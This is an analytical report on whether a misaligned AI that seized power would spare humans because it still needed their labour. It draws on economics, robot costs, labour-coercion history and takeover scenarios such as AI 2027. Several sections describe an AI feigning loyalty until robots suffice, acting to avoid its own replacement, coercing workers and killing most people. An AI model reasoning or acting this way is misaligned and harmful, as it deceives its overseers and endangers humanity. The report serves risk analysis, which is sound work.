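Tractors replaced horses slowly, partly because early tractors were clumsy. The first general-purpose tractor that could work between rows of growing crops came out in 1924, and in 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. Horses also became cheaper to feed as tractors replaced them, because the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930. Cheaper food might likewise keep people in work for longer, but it did not stop tractors from replacing horses, which also needed shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time.

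Some work for horses remained even after most had gone. Csorba reports that about a third of American farms used a horse or mule for at least one day of farm work in 1956, but two-thirds of those farms used their animals for fewer than ten days. A horse needs food every day of the year, as would a person whom an AI kept at a remote mine for occasional jobs.

Economists who expect people to stay employed often use arguments that somebody could have used a century ago to predict that most horses would stay in work. One common argument is that machines make goods cheaper, so customers have money left over for other things, and making those things creates new jobs. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* (2015) makes this comparison with horses in response to the economic historian Joel Mokyr and two colleagues, who think most workers will still have useful tasks in a heavily automated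 economy.

According to the post, people have done better so far because every earlier machine needed a human brain to control it. This is a good reason to doubt that we can learn much about AI-controlled robots from the last two centuries of rising wages.

### Trading with ants

People who doubt that an AI would have any use for us sometimes point out that we don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Katja Grace (2023) argues that this isn't because ants are weak or have nothing to offer. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, drive other insects off crops, or carry glue into cracks that no person can reach. We couldn't get most of this work by force, because killing the ants would leave us only their dirt and crumbs.

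Grace also estimates what the ants' labour would cost. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar. She raises this to $5 because the ants might want more than bare subsistence. She then supposes that a colony can strip the meat from a 1.5-kilogram animal in three weeks, or about 70 grams a day. That probably outweighs the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria, so the ants could clean the floor for about $5 a day, whereas a human cleaner in the United States charges about $35 an hour.

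Grace concludes that the main obstacle to trading with ants is communication. We can't tell them what we want or promise them something in return, and they may not have the memory to keep a bargain. An AI can talk to people. Even a simple agreement could be worth making. If we could tell ants to leave the house in return for a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would be better off than if we poisoned them.

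She is right that a weak creature can still be worth paying. But communication matters less than she suggests, because beekeepers get honeybees to pollinate orchards by moving the hives, without explaining anything to the bees. In addition, her ants are valuable because they can do things that people can't. People would have no such advantage over an AI once its machines could do every task.

Grace largely concedes this. She thinks AI systems will probably be able to do everything people do at some point, and that we will then be less useful to them than talking ants would be to us. She asks whether an AI might want to trade with ants for longer than with people. But she argues that this need not happen as soon as AI becomes powerful, and that people might keep many niche uses for a while. That is plausible for the years when an AI is in charge but its robots still can't repair an old refinery,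 though it does not help people much after that.

### Work that depends on being human

Susskind gives two further reasons to think some paid work would remain, neither of which depends on people being more productive than machines. The first is that customers may prefer a person. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, yet chess has since become more popular than ever, because people like watching other people play. Some customers will pay more for a hand-tailored suit, and someone who is dying may want the company of a person who can feel sympathy and not just recognise distress. The second is that people may believe a human ought to do certain jobs, such as sentencing a criminal, however well a machine could do them.

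Both reasons depend on human tastes and moral beliefs. A misaligned AI would not care whether a human had made a suit or sentenced a criminal, so comparative advantage is the only one of Susskind's reasons that would apply to it. A small group of human owners might well want human nurses, musicians and tennis partners, but they could not use very many. If 10,000 owners each employed a hundred people, that would be a million jobs in a world of eight billion people.

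Horses did benefit from human tastes. Kilby cites an industry estimate of 9.2 million in the United States in 2003, though official surveys that left out many private owners found far fewer. Most were kept for recreation, sport or companionship. Their numbers recovered because a large part of the population could now afford to own one. If only a few thousand people could have afforded a riding horse, there would have been far fewer horses.

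Susskind does not claim that the remaining work would pay enough to live on. In some of his models, machines push people into a shrinking set of tasks until their wages fall to zero. Other economists have built models in which wages keep rising, but that result depends heavily on whether the economy keeps creating new tasks at which people have a comparative advantage. Susskind also thinks that the preference for human workers could weaken. If a machine's diagnoses became much better than a doctor's, for example, few patients would insist on the doctor.

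### Wages below subsistence

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for Epoch AI, explains how wages could fall that far. Matthew Barnett uses "AGI" for AI that can replace people in all work, including physical work. He begins with a standard formula for what an economy produces:

output = *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ

*L* is the amount of labour, *K* is the amount of capital, such as buildings and machinery, and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents *a* and *b* are positive numbers that add up to 1 or less. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals what one more worker would add to output:

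wage = *a* × *A* × *L*ᵃ⁻¹ × *K*ᵇ

Because *a* is less than 1, wages fall when labour increases and nothing else changes. AGI would greatly increase the supply of labour, since every robot or copy of the software counts as another worker. Suppose *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4. If AI multiplied the supply of labour by 100 and nobody built any more factories or roads, wages would fall to about 16 per cent of their previous level. If buildings and machinery also grew a hundredfold, wages would return to where they started.

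Barnett thinks wages might hold up or even rise for many years after AGI, because AI workers could build factories and invent better technology. In the long run, he expects land and energy to run short because investment cannot create more of them. If land is added to the formula with an exponent of 0.1, and the exponent for capital falls to 0.3 to make room, a thousandfold increase in both labour and capital would halve wages. Doubling *A* would offset this. On these numbers, shortages of land would lower wages very slowly as long as technology kept improving.

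Barnett's long-run pessimism therefore depends on technology eventually reaching its limits. He calculates that if productivity grew by only 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years, it would increase by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So growth must stop at some point, but this calculation doesn't show that it will stop within a century.

When people are the only workers, starvation sets a lower limit on wages. If pay falls below subsistence, some workers die and employers have to compete for the rest. But if robots can do the same work, employers don't have to raise wages when workers die. Pay can keep falling until it matches the cost of running a robot, which may be much less than the cost of feeding a person. Barnett points out that this is consistent with comparative advantage. A person could always find something useful to do, but the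 pay might not buy enough food.

He guesses there is about a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within twenty years, and a 2 in 3 chance within a hundred. These are personal judgements that also allow for laws protecting human workers and for customers who prefer human labour. The formula can't give these odds because it doesn't predict when AGI will arrive or how fast technology will improve afterwards.

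Barnett is broadly optimistic about human welfare and does not predict mass starvation. People could live on investments, welfare payments or charity even if their wages were worthless. But a misaligned AI would have no reason to pay for any of these. If a few people owned the economy, almost everyone else would have no investments and would depend on the owners' generosity or on a government that could tax the owners. Barnett also warns that people could lose their wealth through expropriation or revolution, and would then be unable to earn a living.

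### What a robot costs and what a person costs

An employer who cared only about cost would compare the price of an hour's work by a person and by a robot. Suppose a robot costs $20,000, excluding power and repairs, and works 16 hours a day. If it lasts five years, it will work 29,200 hours at about $0.68 an hour. If it wears out after six months, as Lee's doubts about durability suggest it might, each hour will cost about $6.85.

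An estimate of what a human worker would cost can start from the extreme poverty line, which the World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) set at $3 a day. The line reflects what 23 low-income countries regard as the minimum for food, clothing, shelter and other basic needs. A worker who lived on $3 a day and worked ten hours a day, six days a week, would cost about $0.35 an hour.

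That is only half the cost of the durable robot, but it leaves out the cost of raising the worker. Eighteen years of childhood at $3 a day cost $19,710, almost exactly the price of the robot. Spread over forty years of work, this raises the worker's cost to $0.51 an hour. Somebody also has to look after the children and nurse the sick. If every two workers needed one full-time carer, who cost just as much to raise and feed, an hour's work would cost $0.76.

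| Worker | Cost per hour of work |
|---|---|
| Robot that lasts five years | $0.68 |
| Robot that lasts six months | $6.85 |
| Person on $3 a day, own living costs only | $0.35 |
| The same person, with childhood included | $0.51 |
| The same person, with childhood and carers included | $0.76 |
| Person on $8.30 a day, with childhood and carers included | $2.11 |

The last row uses the World Bank's poverty line for upper-middle-income countries. Even at that very poor standard of living, a robot would have to last only about 20 months to be cheaper than a person. People could therefore compete with a durable robot only if they lived close to bare subsistence.

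Electricity would add only about 5 cents an hour to the cost of running a robot that used 500 watts, at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. Repairs could add much more. If they cost as much over five years as the robot itself, an hour of its work would cost about $1.37 before power. A robot that took two and a half times as long as a person, like those at the ZhaoFeng bearing factory, would cost $1.71 for each hour of human work it replaced, even without repairs. If robots were slow or fragile, it could therefore pay to keep people working at a standard of living somewhat above the poverty line.

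Keeping people alive could also cost less than the table suggests. The World Bank measures its $3-a-day poverty line in international dollars, which have the same buying power as US dollars had in America in 2021. Food and shelter cost less in poor countries, so an employer could often provide the same goods there for less than half as much at market exchange rates. People can also survive on less than $3 a day. The World Bank estimates that about 838 million did so in 2022.

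Very poor workers are often hungry or ill, which slows them down and shortens their working lives. An AI might also have to guard people who did not want to work for it. Robots may become much cheaper as factories make more of them. At $5,000, a robot that lasted five years would cost about $0.17 an hour before power and repairs, or half a worker's living costs at the poverty line. Cheaper food could narrow the gap between the two costs for a while, as cheaper hay did for horses. If AI bid up the price of farmland, as Barnett expects in the long run, food would cost more and the gap would widen.

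Somebody has already paid the $19,710 for every adult now alive. An AI that was short of robots might therefore find these adults worth feeding at $0.35 an hour, plus the cost of keeping them fit for work, even if raising a child would never be worth the cost. It might keep existing workers until they were too old to do their jobs, while building robots to replace them instead of supporting another generation.

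## Would an AI that still needed workers refrain from killing people?

An AI that might keep its existing workers until they grew old would have a simpler reason not to kill everyone at once. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that AI systems that wiped out humanity before they were self-sufficient "would be taking themselves down with us". This reason holds regardless of what it costs to keep people alive or whether they have a comparative advantage in anything.

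A team at RAND, an American research organisation, studied how an AI might try to cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer described the results in Scientific American in May 2025. The team concluded that the attempt would fail unless the AI met four conditions. It would have to have extinction as a goal, control key physical systems such as the means to launch nuclear weapons, get people to help it and hide what it was doing, and be able to carry on without human support. It would need this last ability because some people would survive the collapse of society and the AI would have to take further action to kill them.

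Cotra's point gives an AI a reason not to attack, while RAND's suggests that an AI that attacked anyway would shut down while many people were still alive. Neither point rules out an attack that kills most of humanity.

### When an AI might attack anyway

Cotra's constraint affects an AI's choices only if the AI values its future, knows how much it depends on people and can avoid killing them by accident.

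An AI that thought only about its current task might not care what happened afterwards. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes an AI whose individual copies don't mind being shut down, because it happens to them all the time. But the copies as a group try to survive, since survival helps with everything else they want. This is a guess about future systems, but a reasonable one for any AI with long-term goals.

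Dependence on people gives an AI a good reason to delay an attack only if waiting is fairly safe. Suppose an AI wants to survive, but its developers will probably replace it within a year, so it has a 10 per cent chance of surviving if it does nothing. If it would have a 20 per cent chance of keeping itself running after killing everyone, attacking gives it a better chance of survival. A rival AI could create the same pressure.

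An AI could also misjudge what it needs. Even if it had read every manual in the chip industry, it might not know some of what Lee's Taiwanese technicians know, and it could discover this only after they were dead.

On the other hand, an AI may be able to survive without people before it reaches Cotra's milestone. It only has to last until it has enough robots to do the work. If the AI supply chain needs 30 million workers, towards the lower end of Cotra's "tens of millions", and a robot working day and night replaces four people, about 7.5 million robots could do all the work. An AI that had a million such robots and doubled them every year would have 8 million after three years, while its chips might last five to seven years. It could also save electricity, because people would no longer be using any.

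However, a million robots would struggle to run the mines and power plants while also building seven million more robots. And if robots couldn't do some essential task at all, more of them wouldn't help. The example is mainly a reason not to assume that an AI would wait until it was self-sufficient before attacking.

Accidents are a separate danger. An AI that only meant to weaken a government might start a war that destroyed the power grid, or release a virus that spread to the electricians it needed.

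### Taking control while people go on working

An AI wouldn't have to kill many people to rule the rest. *Yes, RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply to the RAND study, gives the example of the Netherlands in 1940, where about 1,150 deaths in a country of 9 million made further resistance seem pointless. That figure appears to count only the German bombing of Rotterdam. More than 2,000 Dutch soldiers also died in the invasion, but the total was still well under one person in a thousand. The reply adds that an AI in control could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time.

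But Germany had a large army to occupy the country, and an AI with few robots would have to rely on human soldiers and police. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AI systems no cleverer than people could defeat humanity if they rivalled it in numbers and resources. They could gain the numbers quickly by copying software, but the resources would take longer because people would have to mine or build most of them.

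A critical review in Lawfare points out that it is still an open question whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. But needing workers wouldn't prevent it from trying. Miners and electricians could do the same jobs after a takeover as before, and the AI would keep running as long as they did.

### How many people the constraint protects

Thirty million workers are about 0.4 per cent of the world's population of just over 8 billion. If each worker needed three others for food, care and family, the AI would have a reason to keep 120 million people alive. That is about 1.5 per cent of humanity, or roughly the population of Japan.

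| Workers needed | Share of humanity | Share including three others per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 3.7% | 15% |
| 30 million | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| 3 million | 0.04% | 0.15% |

The first row covers Lee's suggestion that the number could be in the hundreds of millions. With Cotra's figure of 1,000 workers, the whole protected population would be 4,000 people.

Three others per worker is a guess, but a different number wouldn't change the conclusion much. If each of the 30 million workers needed ten others, the total would still be only 4 per cent of humanity. With three others per worker, the AI would have to need about 2 billion workers, more than half of all people who now have jobs, for its need for labour to protect everyone.

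An AI could stop needing people without having a good reason to kill them. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. If that were the only motive, even a slight reason to spare people could outweigh it. But people might also switch the AI off or build a rival, and removing that threat could be worth far more to it than the extra resources.

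An AI would also find it difficult to kill only the people it didn't need. A virus that killed 98 per cent of humanity at random would leave about 160 million people, but only 600,000 of the original 30 million workers. The AI could direct other survivors through earpieces, but most of the chip specialists would be dead, and a lot of equipment would break down before new crews reached it. The AI would do better to vaccinate its workers first, or to stop supplying everyone else with food and power. Until it could do either, its need for labour would protect many more people than the table suggests.

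A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests in an essay that people might survive as caretakers for an AI that wanted a last line of defence against its own failures. This resembles Stock's idea of people as insurance. Such a role could give an AI a reason to keep people even after robots had taken over their jobs, but only a small, closely controlled population.

### Pollution and neglect

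People could also die without the AI deciding to kill them. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt lists industrial expansion as one way a takeover could kill people. He thinks expansion by an AI that kept full power would cause human extinction unless the AI had some motive to keep people alive. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that people would die as a side effect of an indifferent AI's use of resources.

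The motive might not have to be strong. The commenter who estimated the gain in resources also guesses that keeping Earth habitable would delay an AI by closer to a month than a year. Even so, the commenter puts the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50 per cent.

An AI with workers in Chile, Taiwan and Australia would have a reason to keep the air breathable and the temperature bearable over much of the world, which would also benefit everyone else. But it could supply food, medicine and clean water only to its workers. It could also move them into sealed, air-conditioned buildings, and then it would no longer have this reason to keep conditions outside livable.

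In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin disagrees with Greenblatt about how such deaths would happen. He argues that people would fight back, so they are unlikely to die passively while an AI's industry expands around them. He expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. That seems right for an AI that could do without people. But an AI that still needed 30 million of them would have a reason to stop short of extinction, which makes it more plausible that most but not all people would die.

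### Waiting for the robots

In one of the two endings of AI 2027, according to its summary, the misaligned AI does not attack people while it still needs them. It appears loyal, and its developers trust it with more and more. The American government then uses it to industrialise quickly and build robots. Once there are enough robots, the AI kills everyone with a biological weapon and carries on building.

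The AI hardly has to force anyone to build the robots, because people already want them. Notes to the scenario by Kokotajlo and Lifland give two reasons for it to wait. Waiting a few years would reduce the space it could eventually colonise by only a tiny fraction. If it acted too soon, people would still have nuclear weapons and greater physical power, and might stop it permanently.

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the robot economy to depend at first on human mines and on goods from the human economy. They think robots would later find minerals themselves, including on the seabed, and the robot economy would need more than people could supply. Their example of something people could still sell at a late stage is old equipment, which sellers would find and take to collection sites for scrap.

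AI 2027 gives a coherent account of how an AI's dependence on people could postpone their deaths without preventing them. It is a story about what might happen, so it doesn't show how likely an AI is to behave this way.

Waiting would be risky for the AI, because people might discover its plans. In the scenario, researchers find signs that the AI is working against them, and somebody leaks their memo to a newspaper. Cotra suggests watching for AI systems that try to make themselves more self-sufficient, but a robot factory that serves an AI's plan could look exactly like one that a company builds for profit.

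### Yudkowsky and Soares on being useful

Soares and Yudkowsky argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that happy, healthy and free people "aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem". They argue that people would slow down a superintelligence building a power plant. Doctors who use AI for diagnosis already often do worse than the AI does alone. And if an AI wanted a variety of opinions, it could design minds that differed more than people do and used less energy.

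This is persuasive about an AI that already has better machines than human bodies. It has little bearing on the years before that, when a power plant would stop without people. The diagnosis example has the same limitation, because diagnosis is mental work and the labour argument is about physical work.

In the book's takeover story, the AI doesn't have to do without people from the start. As The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* describes it, the AI tries many ways of gaining power and then releases a highly contagious virus that seems mild. An AI that still needed workers could use such a weapon if enough of them survived.

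Another page of the supplement, *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, has a better argument about the period when an AI would still depend on people. Keeping hens is the most efficient way people have of getting eggs, yet factory farms keep them in terrible conditions because that is cheapest. Farmers have also bred hens to lay faster and other chickens to grow so much breast meat that some can't walk. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the pressure to treat chickens better comes from people who care about chickens, not from the desire for eggs.

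The egg industry also kills animals it doesn't need. Male chicks of laying breeds don't lay eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat, so hatcheries around the world kill billions of them every year, usually within a day of hatching. Farmers slaughter most hens once they start laying less. The industry would collapse without hens, but this doesn't protect the male chicks or the older hens.

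Unlike hens, workers can understand their situation and refuse to work, which Yudkowsky and Soares don't discuss in their comparison. They regard human survival in any form as a niche possibility, and say in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* that it is "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. Their confidence depends partly on AI moving quickly from needing people to not needing them, and Cotra and Lee disagree about how quickly that would happen.

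### What workers could gain by refusing to work

Lee hopes that people would refuse to take orders from an AI through an earpiece. The threat of a strike could protect them if the AI expected to lose more from the strike than it would gain by harming people. Suppose that sparing everyone would delay the AI by a month, and that a successful strike would set it back four years, about as long as it takes to build 20 million robots in Binder's model. A month is about 2 per cent of four years, so the AI should spare people if it thinks the strike's chance of success is higher than that.

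Workers could therefore have some bargaining power even if they would probably lose. But if people posed a serious risk of shutting the AI down, killing them would be worth much more to it than a month, and a 2 per cent chance would no longer be enough to deter the AI.

To have a real chance, workers would first need to organise. An AI that ran the phones, payment systems and cameras could see them organising and offer more food to anyone who stayed at work. Each worker would be tempted to let the others take the risk. A few hundred engineers in one chip factory could organise far more easily than 30 million miners, drivers and electricians who had never met.

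For a strike to work, the AI must also be unable to replace the strikers quickly. There are now about 120 employed people for each of the 30 million posts, and most of them could learn simple physical tasks from an AI within weeks. Chip specialists and the engineers who keep the grid running are both hard to train, but the engineers have more power because the AI would notice their absence within days.

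If the AI let everyone except its workers die, it would have no one to replace them with, and the workers would have more power over it. An AI that expected strikes might therefore keep more people alive than the work required, so that it could replace the strikers.

Finally, the strikers have to survive the AI's response. It could cut off their electricity, water or food deliveries, and a large city has only a few days' supply of many fresh foods. If the AI could last a month without repairs and the strikers could last only a week without supplies, the strike would fail even if everyone joined it. Workers might do better to threaten sabotage. A large electrical transformer often takes more than a year to replace, so wrecking a few hundred could hurt the AI long after the strike ended, but the workers and their families would lose power too.

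If a few human owners were in charge, a strike would be more likely to end in a settlement, at least while courts and elections still limited the owners. The terms workers could get depend on the cost of replacing them. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* notes that the theory of comparative advantage doesn't determine how two sides divide the gains from trade. It cites a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which wages converge to the cost of the computing needed to copy a worker's skills. While capable robots were scarce, physical workers could ask for far more than that.

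Workers can lose power even if they keep their jobs. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* argues that people could remain employed while AI pushed down their wages and the owners of capital took most of the gains. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but extreme outcome in which AGI concentrates the world economy so much that democratic institutions break down. If that happened, owners could respond to a strike much as a misaligned AI would, though they might still care about the strikers or need them as nurses.

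### Keeping people in essential jobs

AI's dependence on people would be valuable even if it were temporary. If Lee is right that it will last about fifty years, researchers will have decades to learn how to give AI good goals and to catch systems that are hiding bad ones. An early takeover would also be harder, because the AI would have to keep tens of millions of people working after it had shown that it was their enemy.

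Governments could try to make this dependence last longer by requiring that certain jobs be done by people. The electricity grid would be the best place to start, since an AI needs power all the time. The wages would be affordable: employing 100,000 people at $100,000 each would cost $10 billion a year, or less than 0.01 per cent of world output.

But an AI's need for workers would protect them only if it physically couldn't do without them. American railways kept firemen on many diesel locomotives for years after the steam engines had gone, although the diesels had no boiler to stoke and could run without them. Similarly, a law requiring human workers in a power plant that robots could run would be weak protection against an AI that had taken control, because the AI could ignore the law and use the robots. To make the AI depend on people, governments would have to limit the robots themselves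 or build plants that robots couldn't operate.

The usual objection is that competition would make this impossible, because companies would race to automate, as Cotra expects. In AI 2027, people who refuse to use the new AI lose out to rivals who use it. Countries would face similar pressure if they believed robots would decide the next war.

This is a strong objection to relying on companies' promises. A chip maker that employed thousands of workers it didn't need, as a precaution, would have higher costs than its competitors and might build factories more slowly. It is also a strong objection to any broad limit on automation, because the limit would cost more as robots elsewhere improved.

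Competition is a weaker objection to a rule that covers only power grids. Many grid operators have a local monopoly and can pass the cost on to their customers. Regulators already require people in some jobs, such as the licensed operators in the control rooms of American nuclear plants. A country could probably keep such a rule for decades without falling far behind.

A narrow rule would be easier for an AI to get around because the AI would have fewer people to coerce or replace. If it needed only a few thousand grid engineers, it might threaten their families or bribe some of them to train the others' replacements. It could also use robots that companies had built for other purposes. Even if a government kept every robot out of its substations, there could still be millions in warehouses and homes, and an AI that learned to do the engineers' work could take control of them.

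## What has happened to workers whose labour was needed but who could be forced?

An AI that threatened engineers' families to keep a power grid running would be using coerced labour, which has a long history. According to Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, most people who worked for others in the past were coerced, meaning that force or the threat of it made them accept the job or its terms. Their masters needed them, often badly, so their treatment is some of the best evidence of how far being needed protects people who can't refuse.

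### Why scarce workers can lose their freedom

Domar argues in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969; journal publication 1970) that a scarcity of workers can be the reason for taking away their freedom, even though scarcity might seem likely to make them freer.

Evsey Domar's main example is Russia. Moscow fought Poland-Lithuania and Sweden in 50 of the 103 years between 1492 and 1595. It could not pay for its armies out of taxes, so it gave soldiers land and expected them to live off the peasants who farmed it. But the peasants could leave, and once Russia began to conquer the Volga valley in 1552, they had better soil to go to. Russian peasants had been free before 1550, but the government gradually took away their right to move, and a hundred years later they were serfs.

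Suppose land is free and a family can grow 100 sacks of grain a year on its own farm. Nobody in the family will work for a landowner for less than that, so he gains nothing by hiring them. If the government lets only landowners own land, they will still compete for workers, and pay will stay close to 100 sacks. A landowner can live off the family's work only if the family can't leave, and he can then take everything it doesn't need to survive. Domar concludes that a country can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work, but never all three.

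Domar uses a similar comparison to explain when an owner would free a slave. A free worker might be better motivated and produce more, but would also cost more. Suppose a free worker produces 100 sacks and is paid 70, while a slave produces 80 and eats 30. The owner keeps 30 sacks from the free worker and 50 from the slave, so he prefers the slave. If population growth pushes the free worker's pay down to 35, the owner keeps 65 sacks by hiring and has no reason to own slaves. Domar concludes that owners in such a society would free their slaves as long as the freed workers remained poor.

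Plentiful robots could push pay down in the same way, and an AI would then gain little by forcing people to work. It would gain most from force earlier, while robots were scarce and workers could otherwise hold out for high pay.

Domar acknowledges that he can't predict what a government will do. In the American North, free land produced independent farmers because no government tied them to a master. He also acknowledges that his theory fits badly with western Europe after the Black Death, when labour became very scarce but serfdom did not return.

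### Why force suits heavy work better than careful work

Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, separates work that depends mainly on effort, such as carrying ore, from work that depends mainly on care, such as tending vines. An overseer can easily see whether a porter has stopped and can use pain to make him start again. It is much harder to beat someone into pruning a vine well. Fenoaltea cites psychological research suggesting that anger, for example, makes people better at physical tasks but not at mental ones.

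Careless or resentful workers can also do a lot of damage. Fenoaltea estimates that a slave in the American South worked with about $200 worth of buildings, animals and tools that rough treatment could ruin, which was about a quarter of the price of an average slave. A slave in a Roman vineyard looked after vines that had cost about five times his own price to establish, so his owner had more to lose by making him resentful. Temin (2001) argues in *The Labor Supply of the Early Roman Empire* that Roman owners also freed slaves often, which gave the others a reason to cooperate.

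Mining mostly depends on effort, but some of it requires skill or care. Fenoaltea says that at Potosí, a silver mine in what is now Bolivia, unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the rock were free. In the Chocó region of Colombia, where slaves separated gold from loose deposits, an unusually large number gained their freedom. Fenoaltea attributes this to the care the work required.

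Masters could also change the work to make force more effective. On plantations that used gang labour, they divided farming into simple tasks that an overseer could watch closely, and field hands worked in step with one another, according to the National Humanities Center. A master may therefore simplify a complex job in order to use force, even if this wastes some of the worker's skill.

### A model of guns and wages

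Domar's theory suggests that scarcity encourages force, while the usual account of the Black Death suggests that it sets workers free. Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky built a model in which either can happen. It has one employer and one worker, and these are the main quantities:

- *a* is the worker's effort, measured as the chance that the work succeeds.
- *x* is how much the worker produces if it succeeds, and *P* is the price of each unit.
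- *g* is the amount of coercion, which they call "guns". It includes guards, confiscated identity papers and friendly courts as well as weapons.
- *η* (eta) measures how expensive coercion is.
- *ū* is the worker's outside option, or what he would have if he refused the work, before the employer punishes him for refusing.

The employer chooses how much to spend on guns and offers a contract, which promises a wage if the work succeeds and a punishment if it fails. A worker who runs away gets his outside option minus the harm the employer can do to him, so he accepts if

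expected wage − expected punishment − cost of effort ≥ *ū* − *g*

The employer's expected profit is

*a* × *P* × *x* − expected wage − *η* × χ(*g*)

where χ(*g*) is a cost that rises more and more steeply as coercion increases.

Guns let the employer pay less. If a threat cuts the wage for success by $10, it saves $9 on average when the worker succeeds nine times out of ten, but only $5 when he succeeds half the time, so the threat is worth more to an employer who wants a lot of effort. The employer's best amount of coercion, *g*, satisfies χ′(*g*) = *a*/*η*, where *a* is the worker's probability of success and χ′(*g*) is the cost of slightly more coercion before multiplying by *η*.

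If χ(*g*) is *g*²/2, for example, then *g* = *a*/*η*. A worker who succeeds half the time faces 5 units of coercion when *η* is 0.1. If the cost of coercion halves, he faces 10 units for the same effort, and the employer will then demand more effort. He ends up with *ū* − *g*, so he is worse off by more than 5.

This implies that coerced workers are worse off with a more productive employer, because the employer wants more effort and uses more force to get it. It also implies that workers with poor outside options suffer more coercion, although they need less persuading to stay. Coercion always reduces the combined welfare of employer and worker, but it can still raise output, so the fact that slaves produced a lot is not evidence that slavery was good for society.

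In the model, scarce labour affects coercion in two opposing ways. Less gets produced, so prices rise and each worker's effort becomes more valuable, which encourages coercion (the labour demand effect). Employers who don't use coercion also pay more, which gives workers who can escape a better alternative and discourages coercion (the outside option effect).

Suppose that before an epidemic, a coerced worker's successful output is worth 100 and a free job pays 40. If the epidemic raises the value of the output to 130 and the free wage to 50, the gap widens from 60 to 80 and coercion increases. If the free wage rises to 80 instead, the gap narrows to 50 and coercion falls. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that western Europe after the Black Death was like the second case. Serfdom became harsher in eastern Europe, where western buyers wanted the region's grain and peasants had few strong cities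 to run to.

A worker's outside option also depends on whether he would just run into another coercive employer. If the chance of that is γ (gamma), then

*ū* = free wage − (γ / (1 − γ)) × average coercion

Each unit of coercion elsewhere lowers a worker's outside option by one unit when γ is 0.5 and by nine when γ is 0.9. An AI that controlled nearly all workplaces would therefore hardly need to chase workers who left, because they would have so few other places to go.

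Labour scarcity has a third effect if employers have to pay for guards before they know how many workers they will find. It makes coercion less attractive, because employers may pay for guards and then find no workers. This would matter less to an AI that could use phones and cameras that people had already bought.

The model has a serious gap for this report's question because it assumes that a needed worker stays alive and deals only with how well he is treated. The employer in it never kills anyone and never has to replace a worker who has died.

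### The labour draft for Peru's mines

From 1573 to 1812, the Spanish government ran a labour draft, the *mita*, that forced more than 200 Indigenous communities in Peru and Bolivia to send a seventh of their men at a time to work in mines. The men dug silver at Potosí or mercury at Huancavelica, and some had to travel as far as 1,000 kilometres. Refiners needed the mercury to extract silver from the ore. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell, 2010) gives the quota as 14,181 conscripts from southern Peru and Bolivia for Potosí and 3,280 from central and southern Peru for Huancavelica.

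The government turned to force when labour became scarce, as Domar would expect. The mines had produced a lot of silver with free workers in the 1550s, but epidemics then killed so many people that wages rose. The draft was meant to restore the old level of output. Officials also had to worry about depleting the population, as earlier Spanish mines in the Caribbean had done, and taking only one man in seven limited that risk. Each conscript had also already been raised at his village's expense.

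Melissa Dell studied whether the draft still affects people two centuries after it ended. She compared drafted and exempt districts only along a stretch of the draft's boundary in southern Peru that cuts across the Andes, because much of the boundary followed the edge of the mountains, where the terrain itself could explain differences in how people live. Districts on both sides of this stretch have about the same altitude and share of Indigenous households, and they paid similar taxes just before the draft began. If living standards change abruptly at this line, the draft is a likely cause.

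She found that household consumption in 2001 was about 25 per cent lower in the districts that had sent men. Stunting (being very short for one's age, often because of poor nutrition) was about 6 percentage points more common there among schoolchildren aged six to nine.

The result for children is more reliable. Within 50 kilometres of the boundary, Dell had height data for about 100,000 children but consumption data for only about 1,000 households. In her most flexible statistical model, which allows living standards to vary with latitude and longitude, the estimated drop in consumption is still large but could be due to chance.

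The damage seems to have lasted because of how land was held and where roads were built. The government discouraged large estates in drafted districts, since their owners would have competed with the mines for workers. Elsewhere, estate owners used their political connections to get roads built that smaller farmers still use. After the draft ended, Peru abolished communal landholding without giving villagers land titles they could enforce, and outsiders took much of their land. Dell offers this explanation as a hypothesis. She also can't rule out that the most capable people fled the draft and passed on some of their advantages to descendants elsewhere.

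The draft lasted nearly 240 years, so the villages survived while the Spanish needed their labour. When the silver ran out, the Spanish abolished the draft. The villagers could go on farming because they had never depended on the mines for food and nobody was building machines that required their fields.

### Slaves before and after the trade ended

Whether a master kept workers alive depended partly on how much it cost to replace them. In the eighteenth century, a sugar planter in Jamaica could buy an adult captive from a slave ship, and many planters reckoned that this was cheaper than raising a child. Traders landed about a million Africans on the island, though merchants sold some on to other colonies. Only about 310,000 slaves lived there in 1834, when Britain began to free them. The planters needed slaves as a group, but they could work any one slave to death and buy a replacement.

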